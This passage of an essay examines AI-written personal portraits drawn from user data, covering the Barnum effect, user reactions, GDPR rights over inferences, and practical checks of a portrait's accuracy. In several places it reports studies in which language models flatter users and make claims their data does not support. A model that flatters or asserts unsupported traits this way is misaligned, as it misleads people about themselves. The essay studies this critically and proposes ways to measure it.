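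The case that portraits flatter users therefore rests mainly on studies of advice and doubtful claims. Applying those results to portraits assumes, among other things, that excusing someone's behaviour and praising their taste come from the same tendency. Jain and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, because they found that different forms of sycophancy responded differently to personal data.

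Another assumption is that a reading list affects a model the way a memory profile does. This may not hold, because the profile in the advice study was background to a question about something else, while in a portrait the data is the subject. A model that has to account for 96 crime novels may express less general approval.

The inference also holds only if a model can be sycophantic when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. Du and colleagues argue that chatbots flatter mostly in response to a view or feeling the user has stated. A list of books contains neither, but a request such as "What makes my taste special?" expresses a view because it presupposes that the user's taste is special.

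All three assumptions are plausible, and short personality descriptions were the profiles that increased sycophancy most in the advice study. It's reasonable to expect some flattery in portraits, but the advice results don't show how much.

However, models don't always flatter the people they describe. Fable's roasts show that a company can get unflattering portraits by asking for them, so instructions can override a model's tendency to praise. In the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, the model sometimes described people less kindly than they described themselves.

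Companies have also worked to make newer models less sycophantic, with some impressive results. Claude 4.6 Opus almost never agreed inappropriately in the Meta study, with or without a profile. But a good result on one test may not carry over to another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate was only 1.5 per cent with a matching profile in that study, whereas Bensal and colleagues found that Mem0 raised the same model's rate on moral questions from 1.6 to 40.2 per cent. None of these studies includes the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they can't show whether the problem has since shrunk.

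### One list with two owners

A fairly simple experiment could measure flattery in portraits directly. Researchers would give a model the same list of books twice, in separate chats with memory switched off. One prompt would say "I read these books" and the other "A stranger read these books". Both would ask for a description of "the reader" in the third person, so that graders couldn't tell which prompt had produced each portrait.

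The graders would count favourable and unfavourable claims, and the researchers would calculate:

owner's bonus = (favourable − unfavourable claims about the user) − (favourable − unfavourable claims about the stranger)

Suppose the portrait of the user contains nine favourable claims and one unfavourable one, while the portrait of the stranger contains six favourable and three unfavourable. The bonus is (9 − 1) − (6 − 3), or 5. Praise that the list supports should appear in both portraits and cancel out, so the graders wouldn't have to decide how much praise the reader deserves. Because replies vary by chance, the researchers would need many lists and several portraits from each. With 200 lists, two prompts per list and five portraits per prompt, they would compare 2,000 portraits.

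The Deezer experiment by Sguerra and colleagues is a partial precedent because participants rated portraits of themselves and of strangers. But those portraits came from different listening histories, and the ratings measured whether people recognised themselves. The experiment proposed here would keep the list the same and change only its stated owner.

Adding a prompt that doesn't mention an owner would show whether the model was praising the user or judging the stranger harshly. Repeating the test with a memory profile would show whether personal data increases the difference in treatment, as it increased sycophancy in advice.

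A bonus of zero wouldn't prove that a model is fair, because the model might flatter every reader equally. The ratings in Shang and colleagues' study suggest that this could happen. To check, researchers could collect lists from 1,000 randomly chosen readers and count how many of the model's portraits describe the reader as reading more widely than most. That can be true of at most half of the readers, so if 700 portraits include the claim, at least 200 of them are wrong.

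A positive bonus could also come partly from tact. Most people would describe a friend's bookshelf more gently to the friend than to someone else, and they can do this without saying anything false, by leaving out unkind remarks. The graders could distinguish tact from flattery by looking for contradictions between the portraits. For example, tact alone wouldn't explain why a model calls the user "exceptionally widely read" but describes the stranger with the same 240 books as "a fairly typical crime reader".

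## Why people accept a portrait, and what it does to them

If a model tells a reader that they are "exceptionally widely read", they will probably agree, and so would many other readers if told the same. Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement since the 1940s.

### Forer's classroom experiment

The best-known study is Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Bertram Forer told the 39 students in his introductory psychology class about his own personality test, which covered things like hobbies, reading matter and secret hopes. The students asked to take it. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

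All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands. He used that day's quiz as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody could read a neighbour's sketch. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5. The average student accepted about ten of the 13 statements. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

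Psychologists now call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. The effect is the tendency to accept a vague or general description as true of oneself in particular. A *Barnum statement* is one that most people would accept in this way.

Forer wrote that the students had been "gulled", but they were right to accept some of the statements. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research, argues that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit. In Forer's class, 38 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and most of them probably were. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic".

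The students mistook common truths for evidence that the test worked. Their ratings of the test had no significant relationship to how many statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Something similar may have happened in the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, where 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, even though the model had made mistakes about theirs.

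Forer also found that people later play down how much they believed a portrait. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked 32 of the students to write down their original ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating. Nobody remembered a higher one. For the same reason, a survey asking people whether a portrait had ever fooled them would probably underestimate the number.

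### What makes a description more convincing

In a 1972 experiment, researchers gave people the same description but told some that it came from their own test results and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate, and most later studies of this kind had the same result.

People also accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. Vanity may be only part of the reason. Dickson and Kelly point out that when researchers make a sketch less pleasant, they also change how many people it is true of. For example, "You are usually honest with your friends" is true of more people than "You often lie to your friends".

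The authority of the source matters less than one might expect. In one comparison, people rated sketches from admittedly inexperienced students 4.05 on average and sketches from a psychologist 4.38, not a significant difference. Status mattered mainly for criticism, which people accepted more readily from someone they looked up to. Attributing a description to a computer had no clear effect either, and a 1984 experiment found no sign that a computer's prestige made criticism more acceptable. Those computers produced printouts and could not hold a conversation, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

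A model's portrait can meet all three conditions. It addresses the reader as "you" and uses their own data, so it really is made for them. It often praises them, and it comes from a system they may already trust with medical questions or tax forms.

It can also cite real items, which Forer's sketch could not. Dickson and Kelly mention a suggestion from earlier researchers that one or two strikingly accurate statements may lead a person to accept all the rest. A model with a list of 240 books can put a strikingly accurate statement in every paragraph:

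> From your 96 crime novels to your 12 books of poetry, your reading shows a mind that looks for order but isn't afraid of ambiguity.

Both numbers are correct. But the ending would work just as well if the sentence began "From your cookbooks to your science fiction", so the books aren't really evidence for it.

### Willison's "horoscope"

The same thing happened with a real prompt that became popular in October 2024. People asked ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves, based on all their interactions with it. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried it when his memory profile contained only a few short notes: that he programs in Python on a Mac, speaks and consults, was setting up a test version of a website, and had written several open-source tools.

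ChatGPT replied that he blended "efficiency with creativity" and had a "natural ability to create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". It cited two of his projects, a data analysis tool and some terminal utilities. Almost the only basis for the praise was that he had mentioned these projects. ChatGPT could have written almost the same paragraph about a carpenter who had mentioned a bookcase and a folding desk.

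Willison's main objection was that the prompt misleads people about how ChatGPT works. Its wording implies that ChatGPT can draw on every conversation with the user, when at the time it had access only to the current chat, the saved notes and any instructions the user had entered. People therefore thought the description was based on far more evidence than it was. That part of his criticism is weaker now that ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, although a model with more data can still write general praise.

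Some readers disagreed with him, and he conceded part of their case. He wrote that introspection is hard for most people, and that even a couple of sentences attached to a star sign can usefully prompt self-reflection. He thought people could use the ChatGPT prompt responsibly in this way if they first read the notes it would draw on. A portrait doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose, since someone who reads "You never read out of duty" might realise that they do it all the time.

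### How much a sentence says

Since people readily accept statements that fit everyone, acceptance alone says little about a portrait. A more informative measure compares the people a sentence was written for with strangers:

acceptance ratio = share of intended readers who accept the sentence ÷ share of strangers who accept it

A ratio of 1 means the sentence fits its intended readers no better than it fits anyone else. The Deezer study used strangers' portraits for a similar purpose, but it subtracted ratings of whole paragraphs instead of dividing acceptance rates for single sentences.

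Suppose a model writes each of these sentences for 100 readers whose lists seem to support it, and researchers also show it to 100 other users of the same app. The numbers are invented:

| Sentence | Intended readers who accept | Strangers who accept | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You like a good story, but you also want to learn something." | 96 | 94 | 1.02 |
| "You usually abandon a series before the last book." | 60 | 15 | 4 |

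A company that counted only acceptances would choose the sentence about good stories. But if a person is equally likely to be an intended reader or a stranger before they see a sentence, the chance that they are an intended reader is 96/(96 + 94), or about 51 per cent, once they accept the one about good stories, and 60/(60 + 15), or 80 per cent, once they accept the one about abandoning a series.

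The ratio also has a ceiling, because at most 100 per cent of the intended readers can accept a sentence. Forer wrote his sketch for none of his 39 students, so they all count as strangers here. Since 38 of them accepted that they were self-critical, the ratio for that statement can't exceed 39/38, or about 1.03, however well a model chooses whom to say it to. Twelve accepted the statement about unrealistic aspirations, so its ratio could reach 39/12, or 3.25.

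The result depends on who the strangers are. "You like a good story" would seem more informative if half of them never opened a book. A high ratio also doesn't make a sentence insightful. "You read 96 crime novels" would have a very high ratio, but it only repeats the list. If a sentence mixes books with character, researchers would have to test the claim about character separately, because the titles would raise the sentence's score. The ratio still relies on people's judgements of themselves, which can be wrong.

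People sometimes make a rough version of this comparison themselves. Longo and Kudina describe a Reddit thread in which users shared ChatGPT's guesses about how others would describe them. One user said that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" was "basically everyone on Reddit". "Occasionally self-critical" is close to the statement that 38 of Forer's students accepted.

Experiments suggest that people can judge separately how accurate a description is and how specific it is to them, if someone asks them to. In a 1984 study that Dickson and Kelly review, students rated Barnum descriptions as more accurate than their real test results but less specific to them. Most people who receive a portrait are never asked how specific it is.

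### Predictions from AI, astrology and a personality test

Lee's MIT master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), tested how people respond to a description they believe AI produced. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly one from astrology, one from their personality type and one from an AI model that had analysed their behaviour.

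None of the predictions used their answers. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. They rated each prediction from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all three supposed sources:

| Rating | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
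| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

Participants' validity ratings depended more on whether a prediction was favourable than on its source. After adjusting for other factors, Lee found that participants rated astrology 0.66 points lower than AI, but rated AI and the personality test about the same. They rated favourable predictions 1.37 points higher than unfavourable ones, a difference about twice as large. Lee also reports this as a 36 per cent increase, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts, and would be 48 per cent if the same scale ran from 0 to 6.

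People who believed the astrology predictions were also more likely to believe the AI ones. Lee connects this with "rational superstition", an irrational trust in a technology that seems scientific. A simpler explanation may be that the predictions were similar. In the thesis's examples, the three differ mainly in their opening lines, so a participant who didn't consider themselves impulsive had a reason to give all three low ratings.

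People who believed more strongly in the paranormal also gave the AI predictions higher ratings, and the repeated wording can't explain that. But some people tend to agree with any questionnaire item, which would raise both scores. Analytical thinking made no significant difference to how valid people found the predictions, so a reader can't assume it will protect them. The experiment didn't include any genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have rated those higher.

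### Praise or confirmation

Two tendencies could explain why people prefer favourable predictions. *Self-enhancement* is the preference for praise. *Self-verification* is the preference for whatever confirms one's existing view of oneself, even if that view is unflattering. The psychologist William Swann, who developed self-verification theory in the 1980s, argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, partly because this makes life more predictable.

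The two tendencies lead to different predictions about how someone will receive a portrait:

| Reader's view of themselves | Portrait | If self-enhancement is stronger | If self-verification is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm well read" | Praises their range | Accepts | Accepts |
| "I'm well read" | Calls their range narrow | Rejects | Rejects |
| "I'm badly read" | Praises their range | Accepts | Rejects |
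| "I'm badly read" | Calls their range narrow | Rejects | Accepts |

The two explanations imply different reactions only for readers with a low opinion of themselves. The MIT experiment can't separate them, because Lee didn't ask participants how rational they already thought they were with money. If most considered themselves fairly sensible, the favourable prediction was both flattering and consistent with what they believed.

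Some evidence supports each tendency. In a 1965 study that Dickson and Kelly cite, people with a strong need for approval accepted favourable sketches more readily than other people did, and unfavourable ones less readily, as self-enhancement would predict. But 35 of Forer's 39 students accepted that they were "worrisome and insecure inside", although the same statement also called them disciplined and self-controlled.

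One person can also have both tendencies. In experiments by Swann and others, people with low self-esteem tended to feel better after praise but to judge criticism as more accurate. Such a person might enjoy a flattering portrait without believing it. If so, an app would get different answers to "Did you like this?" and "Is this you?"

Self-verification also means that a person's acceptance of a critical portrait isn't good evidence that it's accurate. Someone who believes they never finish anything will probably recognise themselves in a portrait that focuses on the 12 classics they abandoned, even if they finished nearly every other book on their reading list.

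### Arguing with the portrait

People don't always accept a portrait. Some philosophers fear that people will accept software's descriptions of them instead of working to understand themselves, which one writer has called a "collapse of introspection". Longo and Kudina disagree, because the people in their examples corrected their portraits, joked about them and compared them with other people's. Smith, who had asked ChatGPT for something she didn't know about herself, compared the result to a portrait by "a friend who half remembers me". Longo and Kudina argue that a disappointing description can be useful, because explaining what is wrong with it makes people put into words something they had left vague.

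These cases show that some people dispute their portraits, but not how many. Someone who writes a blog post about a portrait has already spent time thinking about it, while people who read one, feel pleased and close the app leave no account.

*When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026) describes a Melbourne doctor's less critical reaction. ChatGPT summarized his year from 909 conversations and identified three recurring themes: the AI tools he was making for GPs, his work on planetary health, and creative projects with his family. He found the summary accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it "without question". He worries that people who receive such summaries will stop working out for themselves what their lives are about. His essay gives a reason to study this effect, but one person's unease isn't evidence that it happens.

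Arguing with a portrait can also make it less accurate if the user stops only when they like the answer. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people in China who regularly use AI for fortune-telling and studied 1,842 posts from online communities. Users often repeated a question with small changes until the reply matched their expectations. If each reply has a 30 per cent chance of satisfying a user, five tries give them an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one they accept. Repeating a request can show that a portrait depends partly on chance, but only if the user also considers the versions they disliked.

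Users who wanted entertainment or comfort accepted the readings more readily, while those facing major decisions were cautious and treated them as one input among several. A person who enjoys a portrait as a game may not believe it.

### What experiments have found so far

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a large Google DeepMind experiment on personalised chatbots, found fewer effects than many people feared. In the experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them from earlier sessions. Another group's model received summaries of their previous conversations. For a third group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned answers to a long questionnaire into a short portrait of each person, with phrases such as "likes mental challenges", and the researchers added it to the model's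 instructions.

Participants rated both personalised models as clearly more personal than the unpersonalised one, but they didn't feel closer to them. Average closeness scores were 4.22 with the questionnaire portrait, 4.18 with summaries of earlier conversations and 4.16 with neither. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, so the increase seems to have come from repeated use. Personalisation also made no significant difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI, or to their confidence in their own abilities, the study's nearest measure of self-image.

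After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them too soon. But one of these models had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the extra instructions that both models received are a more likely cause. By the end, the group with the questionnaire portrait was no less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, but the other two groups were.

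These results are reassuring about a chatbot that uses a portrait in the background for a week. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of reading one, because the portraits went to the model rather than the participants, and the model had instructions not to speculate about participants' traits. The study also didn't test what happens when a personalised model flatters people. It was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects.

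In Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, people did read what a model had written about them. Twenty-eight participants, nearly all graduate students, each wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote the account in the first person, using a method from therapy that replaces harsh interpretations with more constructive ones. Participants rated both versions from 1 to 5:

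| The text is | Average change after rewriting | People whose rating moved this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True to the self they aspire to be | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| True to their current self | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Their own | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

Most participants also felt less negative emotion afterwards. One was pleased to see a reflection of "the person that I would like to be". Another complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". The life summaries studied by Subbiah and colleagues similarly passed over painful events. For some, the gap between the two selves was unpleasant. One participant said the text "makes me feel inadequate", and another found it so positive that it made their dark side "seem even darker". People with a low opinion of themselves might react to a flattering portrait the same way.

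The study had no comparison group, and people would probably feel less ownership of any text that someone else had rewritten. It measured reactions in a single session, using a 2024 model told to be constructive. Still, it suggests that a description can appeal to people because it resembles who they want to be, even as they recognise themselves in it less. Answers to a single question such as "Does this portrait fit you?" could reflect either reaction or both.

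### Living up to a label

Many fears about portraits involve longer-term changes. For example, someone whom a model calls a solitary thinker may start to turn down invitations. The closest evidence is a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe. Participants read an astrological profile that rated them either high or low in dominance and in liking for change, then answered a personality questionnaire. Those given the "high" profile rated themselves significantly higher on these qualities.

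So a label from an arbitrary source can change how people describe themselves, at least shortly afterwards. The experiment didn't establish whether they behaved differently. Lee's thesis proposes a study of whether AI predictions change how people invest, but it contains only the design.

People who worry about labels often cite the claim that pupils do better when their teachers expect them to, although later research has questioned the original findings. The supposed effect works through the teacher, who treats the pupil differently. A portrait that someone reads once and closes can't affect them this way, because nobody else acts on it. A memory profile could affect its user in a similar way, because the chatbot reads it before replying. If the profile describes the user as a beginner, the chatbot may keep giving them beginners' explanations, whether or not the user has seen the profile.

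A label could also feed back into the data. Suppose a portrait praises a reader for their love of poetry, though only 12 of their 240 books are poetry. Pleased with the description, they read eight poetry books the following year instead of their usual one or two, out of 24 books in total. The next annual portrait can then correctly describe poetry as a third of their reading. No one seems to have measured whether portraits change what people read. If they do, the change isn't necessarily harmful, since the reader may be glad to be reminded of poetry.

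A portrait could also reinforce itself more directly, without any change in the user's behaviour. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that they distrust authority, and the user replies, "Ha, that's so me." The memory software could save "User distrusts authority" as something the user said. The next portrait could then repeat it as a fact, with a real message to support it.

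## When a portrait deserves trust, and how to check one

A user who finds "You distrust authority" in two portraits, with a message of their own behind it, has what looks like a good reason to believe it. The usual argument for trusting a portrait goes like this:

1. The model has seen my whole record.
2. The record shows who I am.
3. The model has no wish to please me.
4. I recognise myself in the result.
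5. So the portrait is reliable.

The model receives the whole record at once when someone pastes 240 titles into one prompt, but not when an app sends 15 of them or summarises them in batches. Giving it more at once seems to help. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues gave one model 200 items per prompt instead of 50, it listed fewer interests (49 instead of 109) but found more of those that the data supported.

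A log shows only part of who someone is, since it seldom records why they read a book or whether they chose it. A model may have no wish to please, but that doesn't make its portrait trustworthy, because some models still produce text that leans towards approval. Recognising yourself in a portrait is usually real but weak evidence that it is accurate. Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, and most of them rated it as a good description of themselves.

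The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four premises were true. A model could read a complete list of books that someone chose and loved, have no tendency to flatter, and still write "You distrust authority", and the reader might agree. The argument also needs the premise that the model claims only what the record supports. In the test by Sun and colleagues, every model often made unsupported claims when it had only three facts.

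If the model had the whole list and the counts are right, its observations about the list are reliable. Its inferences about the reader are guesses, which the reader is often in a good position to check.

### What the portrait is for

How useful this weaker conclusion is depends on what the portrait is used for. If it is used for reflection, a wrong guess does little harm as long as the reader treats it as a question, and even an inaccurate portrait can prompt thought. One participant in the Deezer study by Sguerra and colleagues wrote that rating the portraits "made me reflect a lot on how I value things I listen".

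A portrait used for *recommendations* should be judged by whether it gets the person better suggestions. Whether the person likes the portrait is a poor substitute, since how well users recognized themselves in their profiles was only weakly related to recommendation quality at Deezer. A bad profile is also usually easy to notice, because the user sees the bad suggestions and can ignore them.

*Decisions by others* need far stronger evidence. Suppose an employer uses applicants' favourite artists to predict how conscientious they are, and rejects the lower-scoring half of 1,000 people. The music study by Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 for this trait. At that level, about 56 per cent of the 500 rejected applicants belong in the less conscientious half, and about 220 are wrongly rejected. Choosing at random would have wrongly rejected 250, so the predictions spare only about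 30 people, while making the other 220 rejections look scientific. None of those applicants will know to point out errors in the data, such as a brother's listening on a shared account.

### What 18 people thought of their inferences

The Reflective Layer study, which Monteiro and colleagues published in May 2026, is the best evidence on how people feel about inferences from their own chats. Each of the 18 participants explored the tool for about 15 minutes and picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as interests, goals and relationships. The software then added the remaining inference it scored as most sensitive in each category. One participant had an inference missing, so the total was 215 inferences instead of 216.

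On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' ratings averaged 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. One participant compared the tool to a journal and said it revealed patterns they hadn't noticed in their own logs. Comfort ratings for the inferences averaged 3.97, but 14 of the 18 participants rated at least one inference 2 or lower.

Some of this discomfort came from misrepresentation. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advert the participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it attached the wrong name to someone. Participants considered another 15 inferences accurate but still uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity, and others about research that a participant hadn't yet published.

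People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" about the inference that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected that anyone could work it out from what she had typed.

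Participants thought 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate weren't useful for the system to have. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT for work may see no reason for it to keep a correct conclusion about their family.

The averages may not be typical of everything a chatbot might infer. Half the inferences were included because the software classified them as sensitive, which probably lowered comfort, and the participants were unusually familiar with AI, which may have raised it. The tool also only approximates what a commercial chatbot could infer, and the inferences had no consequences for anyone.

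### When someone else reads the portrait

Participants were much less willing to let other companies use the same inferences:

| Who uses the inference, and for what | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

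These are average comfort ratings from 1 to 5. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns gave the chatbot company 3.56. One explained that they had accepted the loss of privacy in exchange for help with emails, but had never agreed to such an exchange with an advertiser. Others worried that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem. Each question paired a recipient with a use, so the ratings can't show whether people minded the recipient or the use. The rating for outside tools is also uncertain, because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

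Mistakes in a portrait are harder to correct once it has been passed on. The reader of the 240 books can tell a chatbot that the fantasy novels were for a child, but can't tell a company they have never heard of. The company may also receive a claim without its evidence. "May feel pressure to work while sick", at 78 per cent confidence, could reach an insurer as "works while sick", with no sign that it came from one email about a fever.

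The risk of error grows when a recipient draws a conclusion from several claims. If each inference had a 77 per cent chance of being right, as participants' ratings suggest, and errors were independent, two inferences would both be right 59 per cent of the time (0.77 × 0.77), and three would all be right 46 per cent of the time.

### Rights over inferred data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over what companies store about them. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which very probably includes inferences. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of treating both the answers and the examiner's comments as personal data in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had asked to see his failed exam script, because the definition covers opinions and assessments. By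 the same reasoning, "User distrusts authority" is personal data once a company stores it under someone's account.

| Right | What it gives the person | Difficulty with an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, with its purposes and recipients | The person has to suspect that the inference exists |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data, or a statement that completes it | It is hard to prove that "distrusts authority" is inaccurate |
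| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling for direct marketing | Companies can sometimes refuse objections to other uses |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from some decisions that software makes alone | It mainly covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |

Dash and colleagues obtained 2,050 ChatGPT memories by asking users to request their histories under the right of access and donate them. GPT-4o classified 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data, and 7 per cent as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. The 28 per cent is too low as a legal estimate, because even "User likes Nirvana" is personal data if the company knows which user it describes.

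The right to correction is the hardest to apply. Under European regulators' guidelines on profiling, it covers both the profile and the data behind it. But under the Nowak ruling, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so an exam candidate can't correct wrong answers afterwards. A company might similarly argue that its profile accurately records what its model inferred. The user's best option may then be to add a statement, such as "I teach a course on revolutions".

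If the company has already passed the inference on, it has to tell the recipients about any correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people can normally demand to know who those recipients are. In another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. The same rule could apply to a portrait that a landlord relies on heavily when choosing a tenant, although the case didn't involve language models.

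### Counting, and asking which books

The easiest check is to *count with code* or a spreadsheet. Language models are less dependable at simple counting than they seem. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on plain lists with clear separators and no duplicates. On lists of the same lengths, OpenAI's o3 was about 41 percentage points more accurate with the kind of item it counted best than with the kind it counted worst. Telling models to use Python raised accuracy but widened the differences between kinds of item, possibly because the model still has to copy the list into its program correctly.

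The mistakes also vary by model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports that some freely available models tended to replace an odd total with a nearby even one, while Llama tended to count too low. A reader therefore can't correct the error by adding a few books to the total.

Newer models list things far better than they count them. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a test in which models listed the objects in crowded pictures and also stated how many there were. The length of GPT-6.1's list was off by 0.04 objects on average, and its stated total by 7.78. For Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 0.02 and 10.48. The test used pictures, not reading lists, but a user can easily take the same approach by asking the model to write every crime novel on its own line and counting the lines in a spreadsheet. That count will still include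 any book the model wrongly listed as a crime novel.

The next check is to *tie every claim to named items*. If the portrait includes the line "You keep returning to stories of loss", the model should name the books. The reader then checks whether the titles are on the list, whether they are about loss, and whether there are enough of them. The number of titles matters most, because interests that failed the test by Fostiropoulos and colleagues nearly always lacked enough positive evidence. Strong evidence against them, such as many skipped videos or low ratings, was much rarer.

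That test also checked for vague claims. A model judge was given an interest and 50 items, and had to pick out the ones, five at most, that had led to the interest. On reading histories from the website Goodreads, it typically found about 84 per cent of the right books for GPT-5's interests, counting only interests that had already passed the evidence test. A reader can try this with a friend by mixing five books cited for a claim with 45 from other people's lists. The friend will find the five quickly if the claim is "You like novels about shipwrecks", but may have to guess if it is "You distrust authority".

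Since the named titles in a long list can still be a coincidence, the reader also needs another person's list for comparison.

### Labelling each claim

A *provenance label* records where a claim came from. Sun and colleagues propose that memory systems mark each piece of information as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. For a portrait, the simplest labels are "stated", "inferred" and "unsupported". Keeping these labels in storage would be particularly useful. If "User distrusts authority" were stored as "inferred", a model writing a later portrait couldn't so easily present it as something the user had said.

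Nobody seems to have tested whether these labels help people judge a portrait. There is indirect evidence that models can apply them. When Sun and colleagues asked models to list inferences with the evidence for each, the judge found few errors. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well users' histories supported each memory. In a check of 50 memories, its ratings agreed with two researchers' ratings about 94 per cent of the time.

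The final labels shouldn't come from the model that wrote the portrait, because it may count few unsupported claims in its own work and still have made many. A different model or the reader can assign them. In the Reflective Layer study, participants used the messages behind an inference to work out whether the software had invented something or misunderstood a real message. The two mistakes need different remedies, because deleting an inference is enough if it was invented, but a misunderstood message may produce the same inference again.

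### Repeating, mixing and asking for a rival

*Shuffling the list and repeating the request* catches many chance claims. A claim that the model would make in half of all its portraits has only about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in all five of a set. Sguerra and colleagues mention sensitivity to order as a known weakness of language models, but nobody appears to have measured it for portraits. *CAPE* (2025), the nearest test, had models answer personality questionnaires themselves. Changing the order of the questions shifted the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected two GPT models, and all four models are now old.

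A claim that survives all five shuffles can still be wrong. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated the same invented people several times, and their agreement with their own earlier ratings averaged 0.965, where 1 is perfect. A model that misjudges someone will probably repeat the mistake, although free text varies more than ratings do.

*Mixing the portrait with strangers' portraits* tests whether it fits this reader better than it fits others. Deezer's participants did this, and it is the only one of these checks that researchers have tried on whole portraits with the people they described. At home, a friend could generate portraits from five other people's lists with the same prompt, remove the titles and authors from all six, and shuffle them. The reader, who mustn't have seen their own portrait yet, then tries to pick it out. A random guess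 would be right one time in six, so it's worth repeating the test with a new set, which lowers the chance of guessing right both times to one in 36. Genres can still reveal which portrait is the reader's, so it helps to test the claims about character separately, on other people as well as the reader.

*Asking for a rival portrait* tests whether the list supports one reading better than another. The user might write, "Using the same books, make the strongest case that this person likes clear answers." The model will almost certainly find a case because it has been asked to, so the useful comparison is whether the rival is based on more books, fewer, or the same ones. If both portraits are based on the same 96 crime novels, the list doesn't support one over the other.

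Another useful check is to have a different model write a portrait from the same data. Fostiropoulos and colleagues found that at least three of seven models independently supported 36.8 per cent of the interests in one comparison. Such agreement makes it less likely that a claim is one model's quirk. It doesn't help when several people share an account, because that would mislead all seven models. Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing rival portraits helps people judge their own.

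### Editing the profile

If a service bases its recommendations on a profile, users can edit the profile and see whether the recommendations change. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from Meta's own evaluation. In the Instagram system that Guo and colleagues describe, users can add an interest such as painting or remove one such as reality television, and their edits override anything the system infers later. On average, users got a matching video the same day for 79.6 per cent of the interests they added.

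That figure overstates the effect of the edits. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the parts that serve added interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Roughly 46 per cent of the added interests would therefore have got a matching video anyway, although the two figures use slightly different definitions. Someone who adds painting and sees a painting video an hour later has little evidence that the edit caused it. Adding a subject they have never watched, such as competitive sheep shearing, is a better test.

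Removing an interest also doesn't always keep it from returning. An extra filter reduced the same-day return of removed interests by 11.8 per cent compared with Meta's existing filter, so some still came back. Adding interests had mixed results. People liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched interests they had added, compared with 9.90 per cent of other recommendations, but spent about 10 per cent less time on each matching video.

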